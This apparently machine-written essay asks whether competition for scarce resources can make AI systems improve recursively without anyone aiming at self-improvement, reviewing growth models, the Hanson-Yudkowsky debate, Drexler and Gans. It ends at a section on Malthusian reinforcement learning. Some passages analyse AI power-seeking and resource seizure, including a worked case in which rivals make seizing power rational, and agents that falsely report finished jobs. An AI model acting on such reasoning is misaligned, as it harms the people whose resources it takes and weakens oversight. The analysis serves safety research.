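# Can competition for resources make AI systems improve recursively without a goal of self-improvement?

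## What the question asks and how to test an answer

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable AI systems, which in turn give more help with building the next ones. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good reasoned that the machine could design even better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects Good's passage with the present debate and asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to.

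In most accounts of recursive self-improvement, somebody intends the improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says it has not yet achieved. Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks each version of its Claude models could soon build the next without human involvement, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The intent is clearest in Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, which predicts AI workforces of hundreds of thousands whose only objective is to make themselves smarter. For now, people set most of the goals. One interviewee told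 Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

An alternative starts from scarcity. Suppose that many AI agents (programs that observe their surroundings and act to affect them) rent processor time by the hour. Some book flights and others reconcile invoices. None of them does research on AI, and nobody has told them to get better at anything. There is less processor time than they could use, so the agents that earn more run more copies, and those that earn too little stop running. A year later, the survivors may well be more capable than the agents that started. If their greater capability also makes the next year's gains come faster, capability compounds even though no agent was working toward that.

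The word "self" in "recursive self-improvement" need not imply a goal. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use it only to mean that a process builds on its own results. They name three mechanisms for this: better code and designs, better data, and division of labour among agents. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI could change the pace of its own development without any individual system redesigning itself. For them, the defining feature is that the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Improvement is therefore recursive when a gain in capability raises the rate or range of later gains, so a single gain does not count, however large.

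### Three places where an aim can sit

The phrase "without a goal of self-improvement" is ambiguous unless we specify whose goal we mean. An aim of becoming more capable can exist in three places.

The goal of self-improvement can be part of the agent's own objective or instructions. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), for example, the experimenters prompted some language-model agents to reason about their own thinking, their competitors and their long-term strategy before acting, and called them "Strategic Self-Improving Agents". The market results of such agents are therefore not evidence that AI systems improve without being told to.

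Self-improvement can also be an instrumental goal, meaning one the agent pursues only because it helps with something else. The classic argument for this is in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a published conference talk, gives a shorter version with the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot chooses whatever actions are most likely to win it games, and a sufficiently powerful robot could change its own software and hardware. A more efficient algorithm would help in every later game, not just one, so by the robot's own measure self-improvement is among the most valuable things it can do. The argument doesn't depend on chess, and it also applies to acquiring space, time, energy and matter, because more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract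 them.

The argument applies only if the system can foresee the effects of its actions and can either change itself or get around whatever stops it from doing so. A simple program that cannot represent its own code has no instrumental goal of improving that code, whatever its objective. The argument also fails for some unusual objectives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the examples of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. The conditions on foresight and self-modification matter in practice because many agents in simulations of competition meet neither, while many language-model agents meet at least the first to some degree.

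Finally, the aim can be in the outer loop, the procedure that determines which agents a designer, firm or simulation copies, changes or removes. A programmer who writes a hundred chess programs every evening and keeps the best one every morning is aiming at better chess programs, though none of the programs has that aim. An outer loop can also lack this aim, because the rule that allocates a resource may only clear memory when memory runs out.

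Selection is change in a population that happens because some variants get more copies or more funding than others. It can raise capability even when no agent has an explicit or instrumental aim of improvement. For example, a machine might run 1,000 programs under a rule that refills the 1,000 places each night with copies of the programs, in proportion to the jobs each finished that day. If ten of the programs carry an accidental change that lets them finish 10 per cent more jobs, the ratio of changed to unchanged programs grows by a factor of 1.1 a day. It starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 days, because 1.1^48 is roughly 97. After about another 48 days, nearly every program carries the change, and the machine finishes almost 10 per cent more jobs than it did at the start. The programs only did jobs, and the person who wrote the rule may have wanted only to keep the machine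 busy.

This small example shows two limits of selection. First, selection increases whatever the allocation rule rewards. If a program can register a job as finished without doing it, the cheating variant will spread as reliably as a skilful one. Second, the process stops once every program carries the change, because there are no differences left to select. Further progress then requires another accidental change, which is no more likely than the first was. The programs have therefore become more capable without any of them aiming to improve, but the improvement has not been recursive.

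Omohundro argued in a talk that both economic competition and evolution push agents towards more rational behaviour. If a trader prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, rivals can charge for each move round the circle, leaving the trader in the same city with less money. Rivals therefore have an incentive to look for such faults, and competing species similarly exploit each other's faults. But this pressure, as Omohundro observed, reaches only the faults that competitors currently exploit, whereas a system that deliberately examines itself will look for every fault it might have. If that is right, competition without a goal of self-improvement is the weaker source of improvement, since it corrects faults piecemeal and only after somebody has profited from them. The improvement could still compound, provided that rivals became better at finding faults as the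 population became better at fixing them.

### The growth equation

The difference between a gain and a recursive gain can be put in one equation. Let A be capability on some stated measure and let t be time. Then

dA/dt = cA^φ

where dA/dt is the rate at which capability grows. The constant c stands for everything that drives progress from outside, such as money or human effort, and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly the present level of capability affects the speed of further gains. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same equation with other letters. When φ is 0 the right-hand side is just c, and capability rises by the same amount each year no matter how much it has risen already. When φ is negative, each gain slows the next. Recursion needs φ above 0.

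How far above 0 matters a great deal, and doubling times show why. Integrating the equation from A to 2A gives the time that one doubling takes, which for any φ other than 1 is

T = A^(1−φ) × (2^(1−φ) − 1) / (c(1−φ)).

Replacing A with 2A in the formula shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before it. At φ = 1 the formula becomes T = (ln 2)/c, which does not depend on A. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

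| φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 512 years | linear, no recursion |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | about 23 years | quadratic |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | about 16 days | hyperbolic |

In the last row, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4, years. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the modelled quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do so, and takes the date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then. Hyperbolic growth can still describe a long stretch of history. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional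 to its size. That corresponds to φ = 2, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, though few of the people involved can have been trying to increase the human population.

In the row for φ = 0.5, growth is recursive by the definition because greater capability speeds up further gains, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Evidence of recursion is therefore not enough to establish that growth will be explosive.

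Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that a feedback loop supplies no growth law by itself. One has to know what works against it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a useful form of this balance:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the amount by which a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect which survives testing and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks. Converted back to an ordinary scale and ignoring delays, R = 1 corresponds to φ = 1, a stricter threshold than the one for recursion. Feedback can still speed up progress below the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios,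 R never reaches 1, but feedback cuts the time to reach a distant capability level from 96 years to 74. The parameters are illustrative and not based on measurements of a or σ.

Three things make φ hard to infer from a record of progress, and one is that c can rise on its own. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on AI hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold, for a combined growth of roughly elevenfold a year. If investors supply the money for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, the growth in spending is a change in c and gives no evidence about recursion. If they invest because the last generation of models earned well, that growth is part of the loop. The curve looks the same in both cases. Burtsev therefore holds that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence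 of self-amplification.

The value of φ also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating of players, but Ord notes that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so they have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. This makes φ 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale. There may be no fact about which scale is the natural one. A value of φ therefore means little unless the measure is stated, and a φ slightly above 0 on a single benchmark is weak evidence.

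The third difficulty is that each circuit of a feedback loop takes time. The equation treats feedback as instantaneous, whereas a new model may need months of training before it can contribute anything. Ord calls the time for one circuit the generation time, and proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Adding A squared at each step gives hyperbolic growth in the continuous equation, but with a fixed generation time it gives doubly exponential growth, which is slower though still very fast. A market with a fixed settlement day, or a population with a fixed lifespan, therefore cannot show truly hyperbolic growth, however steep its curve.

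A controlled comparison avoids most of these problems. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, distinguishes the system that does the tasks from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes and accepts changes to it. The system can get better at its tasks without the improver getting better at improving it. To test whether the improver has also got better, researchers can start the old and new improvers from the same system, give them equal budgets and compare the gains they produce. The survey reports two such tests. In the first, on a system called MetaRSI-v1, the updated improver added 7.2 points in the next round and the old one added 4.9, with the resources used for the update counted separately. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The second test, on a system called AIDE², was inconclusive, with the two arms finishing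 at about 0.780 and 0.782 after three runs each.

The MetaRSI-v1 result also shows why the method is worth the effort. The gains per round shrank on both paths, so the record of progress alone would have suggested that there was no feedback, even though the revised improver did better than the old one would have. The comparison detects feedback but doesn't determine whether that feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of the work, which in this case it evidently did not.

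### Competition, cooperation, trade and the supply of resources

Agents that share a scarce resource can affect one another in quite different ways, though people often speak of "competitive pressure" as if it were one thing.

When agents compete for resources, one agent's share grows at another's expense. Performance therefore matters only relative to rivals, and an agent that doesn't improve while the others do loses ground. This pressure can produce a great deal of effort, but some of it can be the wrong kind, because an agent can improve its relative position by sabotaging a rival or seizing the resource first, as well as by becoming more skilled. In Burtsev's model, extra effort from competition acts through c, multiplying the baseline rate of progress, but does not by itself change the threshold for self-amplification.

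Cooperation can strengthen the feedback itself. If laboratories publish their methods, an advance at one raises the productivity of the others. Suppose two laboratories each have R = 0.7 on their own, so that improvements fade, and that each one's progress adds 0.4 on the same scale to the other's. Equal improvements at both then lead to further improvements 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large, so the pair amplifies improvements although neither laboratory could do so alone. Burtsev proves the general version for any number of actors. This result is important here because it means a population can improve recursively even when no individual in it does so alone.

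Agents can trade without sharing an aim, and neither has to lose. They trade because they are relatively better at different tasks, and prices give each an incentive to do the work in which it has the advantage. Competition tends to remove the less capable agent, whereas trade can help it survive. Capability may then rise through specialisation, and the gains compound if the agents reinvest the resources they save. Real markets mix all three, as when firms compete for customers, buy from each other and read each other's papers.

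Burtsev has compared two such mixtures numerically. The "global competition" setting has 20 per cent more research effort than the reference case and weak, uneven sharing, while the open ecosystem has 20 per cent less effort and strong sharing. The competitive setting reaches the model's threshold for human-level general AI first, after 9.0 years against 9.8. The open ecosystem then takes only 2.8 more years to reach the threshold for superintelligence, compared with about 4.4 for the competitive setting. The comparison is suggestive, but Burtsev chose the parameters for illustration and also gave the competitive setting twice the feedback delay, so sharing does not account for all of the difference.

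All of these pressures run up against the supply of the resource. Total capability is, roughly speaking, the amount of the resource multiplied by what the agents get out of each unit. If the amount is fixed, competition can only move it from agents that use it badly to agents that use it well, and this comes to an end when the best available agents hold all of it. The textbook description is the logistic equation,

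dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K),

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While A is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. At half the ceiling the proportional growth rate has fallen by half, and at the ceiling it is zero. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between nations, assumes this S-shaped course for a country's AI capability as skilled labour, water and electricity run short, with a longer climb if the country can draw on foreign resources.

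A population of AI systems can get past the ceiling if its gains increase the supply of resources. Systems that earn money can pay for more chips and power stations, which Genewein and colleagues list among the factors that offset resource limits. A population can also use the same supply more efficiently. An agent that needs half the processor time leaves room for a second agent, and if both work on further savings, each round of savings makes room for more agents to work on the next. Ord derives the condition for this from a standard model of economic growth. With computing power held constant and AI doing all the research, φ = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional researchers working at the same time contribute and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential whenever λ exceeds β, even on a fixed stock of machines. This growth eventually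 stops, because there is presumably a best possible algorithm for a given chip and a best possible chip for a given amount of energy. But that limit may be far above the starting point, so a fixed supply is a weaker objection than it first appears.

### Four questions for every case

The cases relevant to unintended recursive improvement range from simulated creatures competing for food to companies competing for processors. Asking the same four questions about each case makes them comparable.

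1. What is scarce, and who allocates it? The resource may be food, memory, money or computing power, and the allocator may be a designer's rule, a market or plain crowding. The answer fixes what selection can favour, and it shows whether the supply can grow.

2. Does capability rise? The measure has to be independent of the competition. Two players who improve at the same pace still win half their games against each other, and an agent can double its market share because its rivals went bankrupt.

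3. Does the gain speed up later gains? This asks for φ above 0 on a stated measure, with outside inputs held constant or accounted for. A comparison of old and new improvers on equal budgets is better evidence where someone has made one. A population that improves for a while and then levels off has usually answered the second question and left this one open.

4. Where does any aim of improvement sit? It may be in the agents' instructions, among their instrumental goals, in the outer loop, or in none of these. The strongest evidence comes from taking the aim away and running the system again. With language models some doubt will remain even then, because a model told only to make a profit can work out for itself that learning would help, and this is just the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro described.

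## Economic arguments about trade and self-improvement, 2008 to 2019

An AI that runs short of a resource can improve itself to get more out of what it has, or it can work for others and buy what it lacks. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about which would benefit it more in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast rise in AI capability. Both thought that AI could speed up its own progress, but they disagreed about whether this would happen inside one system that leaves everyone else behind or across an economy whose members buy and copy each other's improvements. In the second case, improvement could be recursive without any agent aiming at it.

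### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and the links are strong, the set can improve unusually fast. Hanson thought that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool plans to find a promising set of tools and improve it rapidly in private, selling almost nothing until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

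The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, so its head start on self-improving tools was not enough to pull away from the rest of the industry. Hanson thought this happened because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A firm that closes itself off to protect its secrets loses access to that community.

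Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have succeeded as an UberTool, and quantified why. If a firm creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, tools that make its own people 50 per cent more productive speed up its progress by 0.5 per cent. Suppose improvements from all sources raise the firm's productivity by 20 per cent a year. Its staff contribute 0.2 percentage points of that, and the new tools raise their contribution to 0.3, so the firm improves by 20.1 per cent a year. If it stopped taking improvements from outside, it would improve by 0.3 per cent a year.

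Engelbart's tools also helped with only part of the work. They made typing and editing easier, but the hard part of inventing something is thinking of it. A tool that seems to make people 20 per cent more productive may therefore make them only 2 per cent more productive at the kind of work that leads to better tools. Yudkowsky's limiting case was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If it rewrites itself, it may become 50 per cent faster, but the gain happens only once because the faster version finds no improvements that the slower one missed.

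### What changes when an AI rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to escape both limits. Suppose a programmer asks such an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This looks like any other programming job, but the AI itself uses a memory algorithm, so it can install the new one in its own code. It can then do every later job, including the next redesign, with a better memory. Scientists can learn better methods, but they cannot rewrite the brain circuits that do their thinking. For this reason, Yudkowsky did not consider farming or the scientific method the same kind of recursion.

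Yudkowsky based his argument about the speed of self-improvement on history. Natural selection, which does not itself improve, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains, whose design has barely changed in ten thousand years, have produced roughly exponential growth in knowledge over that time. He inferred that if the results of thinking also improved the thinker, progress would either stop almost at once or accelerate rapidly, because a pace that people could follow would need exactly the right degree of diminishing returns. EURISKO, an early program that modified some of its own problem-solving rules, was an example of the first outcome, since it stopped improving after a few useful changes.

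How narrow that middle path is depends on how returns diminish. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers k further ones. As with Burtsev's R, the process stays steady only if k is exactly 1. But growth can also continue indefinitely without running away for any φ above 0 and up to 1, a wide range that rewriting one's own code does not rule out.

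Hanson made a related objection, that economies contain dozens of factors that speed each other up, and together these have usually produced exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two such factors and leaves out diminishing returns can predict infinite growth. So Yudkowsky may well be right that self-rewriting is a different kind of process, but it doesn't follow that it is explosive.

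In this scenario, one system aims to improve itself, either because somebody gives it the task of redesigning itself or because it adopts that task as an instrumental goal, as Omohundro argued. Hanson's alternative does not require a system with this aim.

### Can AIs trade their improvements?

Yudkowsky summarised that alternative, warning that he might be misrepresenting it. In his summary, a large and varied population of AIs has specialised skills, and no single AI is more competent than a person across the board. The AIs trade knowledge and skills widely. Together with their owners and the surrounding economy, they achieve rapid self-improvement that none of them could achieve alone, and the result looks like ordinary economic growth with a much shorter doubling time.

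Yudkowsky thought that it would be too hard for AIs to trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could give a chess program a database of past games, but there was no market in the knowledge that other programs had extracted from them. Even two AIs with identical source code, each seeing an apple for the first time, would form separate concepts of it and need a specially designed language to compare them. Trading would be harder still between AIs of different designs. An AI can therefore install an improvement in itself far more easily than it can sell it to another AI. An AI that understood other designs well enough to adapt their improvements could probably do its own AI research already, and by then runaway self-improvement would have started somewhere.

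Hanson replied that new technologies often start with many incompatible designs and then converge, because common standards let people share improvements. He argued that academic researchers in 2008 had little reason to make their programs compatible, but companies with customers would. The disagreement was then about what makes an AI capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that people can add or replace separately. If AIs with a common architecture improve mainly by adding content, the whole AI sector could grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the others.

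One project could take over the world only if architecture mattered a great deal and the project quickly found many deep insights about it. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million. Hanson thought this was far too little, because a system that could take over a world of roughly ten billion people would need to be about ten billion times as capable as one person. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence is mostly architecture, but neither he nor Hanson had a measurement that could have settled the question.

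Yudkowsky set out three possibilities, which depend on how steeply a technology's gains compound and how hard they are to share. In the first, nobody pulls far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, one project comes to dominate if all keep secrets but not if they share. In the third, one participant can dominate even after the others have shared, perhaps by no longer sharing while still reading what they publish. Yudkowsky thought AI belonged to the third group. Hanson worried that talk of a winner-take-all race would bring one about, because firms that expect a fight to the finish stop sharing. By Yudkowsky's account, such expectations can decide the outcome only in the second case. In that case, fierce competition can shift recursive improvement from the group to a single project, because rivals that stop sharing no longer improve together and the one whose gains compound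 fastest comes to dominate.

The two also differed over self-sufficiency. Engelbart had to buy computer chips from other companies and could not improve them. An AI that controlled its own factories and power supply could apply each improvement to all of them, so Yudkowsky expected more capable systems to depend less on trade. Hanson had called such expectations dreams of autarky in a 1999 essay. He argued that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but that small groups that trade do too, and remain far ahead.

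### When buying is faster than self-improvement

In 2013 Yudkowsky announced a technical paper as a shorter successor to the debate, and hoped economists would work on its open problems. An undated essay by Ben Hoffman, *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, states the condition that the blog posts had left implicit. Self-improvement lets one AI pull ahead of the economy only if it is the fastest way for the AI to become more capable. If the AI could improve faster by earning money and buying what others make, its progress would depend on theirs.

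In Hoffman's model, an AI's intelligence I depends on its software S and its hardware H. It can write its own software, but it has to buy hardware. If it spends a share u of its effort on software and the rest on earning money, then

dS/dt = bIu and dH/dt = cI(1 − u).

Here b is the software improvement that a unit of effort produces, and c is the hardware that a unit of effort pays for. Intelligence appears in both equations because a smarter AI improves software and earns money for hardware faster. Hoffman finds that when software and hardware matter equally, the AI grows fastest by splitting its effort evenly between them, at any fixed hardware price. An AI whose only goal was to become more intelligent would therefore spend half its time working for other people to pay for hardware.

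A small example shows how much this can matter. Let I be the square root of S × H, and let b, c and the starting values of S and H all be 1. The first AI is isolated. It has a fixed stock of hardware and puts all its effort into software, so I grows by 0.5 per unit of time, however intelligent the AI becomes. The second AI is also isolated but builds its own hardware, a quarter as effectively as the market would supply it (c = 1/4). Software is the better investment until time 2, after which the AI divides its effort equally between software and hardware. The third AI trades, spending half its effort on software and half on earning money for hardware.

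| Time | Isolated, fixed hardware | Isolated, builds its own hardware | Trades for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 14.8 | 148.4 |

The first and third AIs start at the same speed. The first only improves itself, but its φ is 0 because the growing shortage of hardware cancels the benefit of its greater intelligence. The trading AI has a φ of 1 and grows exponentially. If an isolated AI also builds its own hardware, both inputs grow, and its long-run growth rate is half the square root of b × c. It would therefore overtake the trader only if its work on software were more than four times as productive as the trader's. Yudkowsky in effect expected an advantage of that kind from an AI that could rewrite itself, while Hanson doubted it.

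The example favors trade because it lets the AI buy any amount of hardware at a fixed price. If many identical AIs bid for a fixed supply instead, each ends up with the same hardware as before, however much they earn. If they still spend half their effort earning money for bids, their intelligence grows by only 0.25 per unit of time and reaches 3.5 at time 10, compared with 6 for an isolated AI that owns its machines. Competition for a resource in fixed supply therefore removes the advantage of trade and also wastes effort. The traders' growth compounds only if their spending leads someone to produce more chips.

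Trade in hardware also does not stop one AI from pulling ahead, since the trader in the table keeps its software to itself. Hoffman points out that if projects share or license their algorithms, anybody can assemble a leading AI when it is profitable. If projects keep their algorithms secret, the leader may gain a large advantage over the next project, and the situation starts to resemble the one Yudkowsky feared.

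The model at first assumes that the AI is trying to maximise its intelligence, an explicit self-improvement goal. Hoffman then considers a for-profit project that pays some of its revenue to investors. It divides whatever it reinvests between software and hardware by the same rule. If it borrows enough, it can buy hardware with the lenders' money and use all of its AI's work to improve the AI. A firm that seeks only profit may therefore have its AI do the same things as an AI that aims to improve itself. In that case improvement is an instrumental goal of the firm, and the AI needs no goal beyond its immediate task.

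### An industry that improves itself

Hoffman's model still has one agent that decides how to grow. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, removes that agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes AI as a collection of services. A service is a task, such as translating a text or designing a chip, that a system performs for a person or another program. Developing a new service is also a task, so AI services can do that too. An industry that could develop a service for any task would have general intelligence, even if none of its programs did.

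Recursive improvement arises in this industry as engineers automate AI research one part at a time. The research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. Automating part of one job produces results faster, and these results make it easier to automate part of another. As this continues, people spend less time on technical work and more on describing what they want and judging what they get. No program has to modify itself, because one stable system builds another, which developers test and release. Drexler writes that there is "no locus of activity" in this process that corresponds to self-improvement.

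Drexler also gives reasons why such an arrangement would outcompete self-modifying agents in a market. The developer of a self-driving car can collect experience from a whole fleet, which may drive millions of miles a day, and use it to upgrade every car. A car that modified itself would learn only from its own journeys. Similarly, a translation program does not become more useful by including a system for AI development. Developers who optimise a program for a task cut the computing power it spends on anything else. When computing power is scarce, competition between suppliers should therefore favour specialised programs that do not improve themselves, while the industry that makes them gets better at making them. Omohundro's argument supports the opposite conclusion, but it concerns agents with lasting goals, and a program that stops after one translation would gain little from improving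 itself.

The aims in this picture belong to people and firms. Drexler expects organisations that use AI services to work hard at instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. A chip designer may want a better chip and a software company a faster testing tool, without either wanting AI progress in general to accelerate. Of the arguments from this period, Drexler's comes closest to describing recursive improvement without a goal of self-improvement, though some real companies plainly do have that goal.

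The model includes no estimate of how strong the feedback is. A later essay by Drexler, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, gives examples of the mechanism. Deep-learning researchers once worked out by hand the derivatives needed to train each family of models. Software then automated this and opened the field to many more people. Better methods for choosing a model's training settings often make the search about ten times more efficient than trying every combination on a grid.

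According to the same essay, relieving a single bottleneck brings only incremental change. If coding takes half the time of a research project and becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. For growth to keep compounding, the industry has to automate one bottleneck after another. Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work, so the loop Drexler described exists, but that alone doesn't show whether φ is 0.1 or 1.

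The later essay also bears on the dispute about trading improvements. Language models can write code, use tools and help train other models. They exchange results as text and code, which a model of a different design can read. This avoids much of the barrier Yudkowsky described, although it doesn't let two differently built networks exchange their internal knowledge directly. Hanson's expectation has held up better on this point. In *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler concluded that the services model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

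Drexler's claim that nobody has a compelling reason to build self-modifying agents is weaker, because it assumes that customers want particular products. A customer who wants money may prefer one agent that looks for any profitable opportunity and needs little supervision, and such an agent would have lasting goals. Drexler conceded that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thought people would probably build such agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He also listed as an open problem how evolutionary pressures might produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that are not nominally agents.

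### Why a far-sighted AI might decline to gather power

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, combines an agent that seeks resources with the kind of specialisation Drexler describes. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI does not aim to dominate anyone, but it could turn any resource that others use into paperclips.

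Gans places this AI in a "jungle economy", a model in which power replaces voluntary exchange. Each person has a strength s between 0 and 1 and owns some resources, and a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. Nobody can form alliances. If the AI is stronger than every person and can always use more resources, it takes everyone's resources.

Strength costs resources, so the AI might not choose to become that strong. It compares the resources held by the next strongest person, f(s), with the cost of the extra strength needed to take them. Suppose that everyone owns the same amount, so that f(s) = 1, and that reaching strength s costs s²/4. The marginal cost is then s/2, which never exceeds 0.5, so the AI keeps gaining strength until it has taken everyone's resources. If reaching strength s costs s² instead, the marginal cost is 2s, and the AI stops at s = 0.5 with half the resources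 still in other hands. In both cases power is an instrumental goal, which the AI pursues only while the resources it gains exceed the cost of gaining them.

So far the AI has been able to strengthen itself directly. Gans now adds two assumptions. An AI can improve only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and to gain more power, it must create one that specialises in gathering power. Gans defends the first assumption by arguing that specialists do mental work better than generalists, an idea that goes back to Charles Babbage in 1832.

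These assumptions give the paperclip AI the same problem that its human makers had with it. Gans says that a creator faces a control problem when its creation has different interests, wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker hold, and is stronger than the creator. The power specialist meets all of these conditions. Its goal is power, so it would spend every resource it could get on gaining more power, and the paperclip AI would be too weak to stop it. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, whereas it can make at least some without the specialist, so it doesn't create one.

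The AI still does research, however. It can safely switch on a specialist that looks for better ways to turn wood into paperclip metal, because that specialist has no power to seize anything. The research specialist won't create a power specialist either, for the same reason that its creator didn't. In Gans's model, AIs keep becoming more capable through research but get their resources by voluntary trade. The model doesn't cover whether each round of research speeds up the next. If each round did, the result would be something like Hanson's trading economy, which in this case AIs would maintain out of self-interest.

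Gans considers two ways the result might fail. First, the paperclip AI might give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans answers that the specialist could never be certain its job was complete, and because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep gathering power just in case. The second and more serious possibility is that an AI can improve itself without creating a separate agent, and can ensure that the improved version keeps the old goal. Self-improvement would then pose no threat to the paperclip AI, which would take everything after all. Gans leaves this question open. Yudkowsky and Drexler differ on it. Yudkowsky's AI rewrites itself, whereas improvement in Drexler's model comes from building separate specialists.

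The result also depends on foresight, because Gans assumes that the AI understands how self-improvement works and everything that follows from it. An AI that sees only that a power specialist would bring in more metal will switch it on. The research specialists need the same foresight, since any of them could make this mistake for its creator. If 100 AIs each independently have a 99 per cent chance of reasoning correctly, the chance that all abstain is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

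The model starts with only one AI, so it omits competition, which makes this problem much worse. One careless AI is enough to release a specialist that takes the careful ones' resources too. In the 2008 debate, Hanson said the main danger from AI projects came from the least cautious project leaders rather than the typical ones, and Yudkowsky agreed. The same applies to Gans's AIs, because restraint protects an AI only from its own creations. After a few such episodes, most resources would belong to systems that are good at gathering power.

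Rivals can change the rational choice even for a far-sighted AI. Suppose an AI holds 10 of the world's 100 units of resources. Gans treats the loss of control as certain, but suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a power specialist would stay loyal and hand over all 100. Creating it then yields 5 units on average, so the AI does better to keep its 10. Now suppose that if the AI abstains, there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival's specialist will take everything, and that acting first would prevent this. Abstaining now yields only 4 units on average, so the AI creates the specialist. It gathers power because it foresees what its rivals are likely to do.

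## Malthusian reinforcement learning: crowding that forces agents to learn

Gans's AIs need a lot of foresight before competition changes what they do. Much simpler agents can also improve under competition, and researchers have tested this with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody shows it the right action, so it learns only from the rewards it happens to find.

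This makes such programs likely to get stuck. If a mediocre behaviour brings reward at once and a better one only after many unrewarded steps, the program usually settles for the mediocre one. A common remedy is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for situations the program has not seen or cannot predict. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different remedy, based on human history. People had spread from Africa to nearly every habitat on land by about 14,500 years ago, and the researchers knew of no evidence that curiosity drove this spread. Climate change and growing populations seemed to them better explanations. The method is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes make a population grow. In the algorithm, a group of agents that gets more reward in one place becomes more numerous there, which makes the place more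 crowded.

### How the algorithm moves agents

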